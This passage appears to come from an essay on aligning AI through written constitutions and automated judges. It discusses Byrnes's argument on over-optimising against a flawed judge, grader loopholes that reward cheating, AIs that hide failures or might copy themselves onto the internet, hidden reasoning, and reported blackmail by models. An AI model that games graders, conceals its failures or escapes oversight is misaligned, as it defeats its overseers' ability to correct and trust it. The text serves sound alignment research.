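Suppose the original model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million attempts, and the judge mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others. With $\beta=1$, training makes it about 148 times as likely relative to the others, which is still only about once in 6,700 attempts. With $\beta=0.25$, the same mistake raises that factor to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the model gives the answer more than 99 percent of the time.

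Byrnes accepts that pushing a language model too hard in training might only make it print nonsense such as "bean bean bean", which its developers would notice and fix by turning the optimisation down. He reasons that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, so too much optimisation makes them worse. But he expects that mild optimisation would leave a system incapable if it gets its abilities from reinforcement learning. Its developers would have to optimise strongly, and they would get a competent system pursuing whatever odd goal the judge's errors favoured.

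Whether this applies to current models depends on how much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes estimated that share at about 1 percent in 2025, but warned that it could grow and that people should worry more if it did. Training with automatic graders has since become a standard way to improve language models, so his distinction between the two kinds of system may matter less over time.

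A reader argued that judges have some advantages. Evaluating work is often easier than producing it, a judge can be as capable as the system it judges, and spam filters work well even though spammers try hard to beat them. Byrnes replied that developers built the successful examples by finding and fixing visible failures, which would not help with an AI that hides its failures. A judge can't easily tell whether a system would copy itself onto the internet if the system never gets the chance. And if the system plans and learns as it goes, an equally capable judge would have to do the same, so developers would need a trustworthy advanced AI before they could build one.

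A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argued that ordinary phrases like "caring about the world" leave many details open, and that strong optimisation will settle them in whatever way is easiest for the system. If the system's output then becomes training data for later judges, the meaning of the words can drift. Anthropic's method has such a loop, since Claude writes material that trains future versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that the loop improved behaviour in their experiments, but they did not test whether the meanings would stay stable over many generations.

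According to the "specification trap" argument, from December 2025, no fixed statement of values can by itself keep an increasingly capable AI aligned, whether the statement is a reward function, a learned model of preferences or a constitution. The argument rests on three claims. First, facts about what people do and prefer do not settle what anyone ought to do. Second, people's values conflict in ways that no single scale can resolve. Third, a powerful AI will create situations that the statement's writers never foresaw. This third claim extends Waismann's point about open texture from single words to a whole set of values.

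These are good reasons not to treat any specification as final, but they don't show that a specification is useless. Parents can't derive an "ought" from facts about behaviour either, and children still learn to be kind. People can also revise a constitution when it fails in a new situation, if they notice the failure and the AI allows the change. The argument is strongest against a system that would permanently lock in its first goals.

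### Auditing a text that a neural network interprets

A constitution is much easier to read than Ku's code, and people with no technical training can argue about what it should contain, which helps with validation. But the text has no effect until a neural network interprets it, so an auditor who approves every sentence still doesn't know how the network will apply the text.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can trace the steps a language model takes to reach a judgement. Sergot and colleagues' program could list the rules it used to decide that someone was a citizen. A language model can write an explanation of its judgement, but the explanation may leave out what produced it. Lindsey warns that this problem is getting worse because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing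 out its steps.

Contradictions are also harder to find in prose than in code. When two exceptions in a Catala program conflict, the program stops and reports where they are. A language model that reads two conflicting principles simply gives an answer. *Constitutional AI Alignment* compares this to a supreme court resolving a conflict in the spirit of the document, and suggests that the text should state which principles take precedence. But courts publish their decisions and usually follow earlier ones, whereas a model might resolve the same conflict differently the next time, and nobody would know without testing both cases.

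If a company replaces its judge with a newer model, the same sentence in the constitution may produce different rankings, and comparing versions of the text would not reveal the change. Developers could keep a large set of past cases and check which verdicts have changed. They could also compare how several models interpret the same passage, as Vernie and Grabmair did with EU law, but models that learn from much of the same text are likely to share mistakes.

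It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted the constitution or only learned to recite it. Kutasov and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less. But the models' answers about what "Claude" believes differed from their answers about their own beliefs, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who asked only one of the two questions could be misled.

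A model trained on a constitution may also be trained on thousands of programming tasks with automatic graders, and a grader with a loophole rewards cheating even if the constitution requires honesty. An auditor would therefore have to check the graders as well as the constitution, and check that the two do not reward opposite behaviour.
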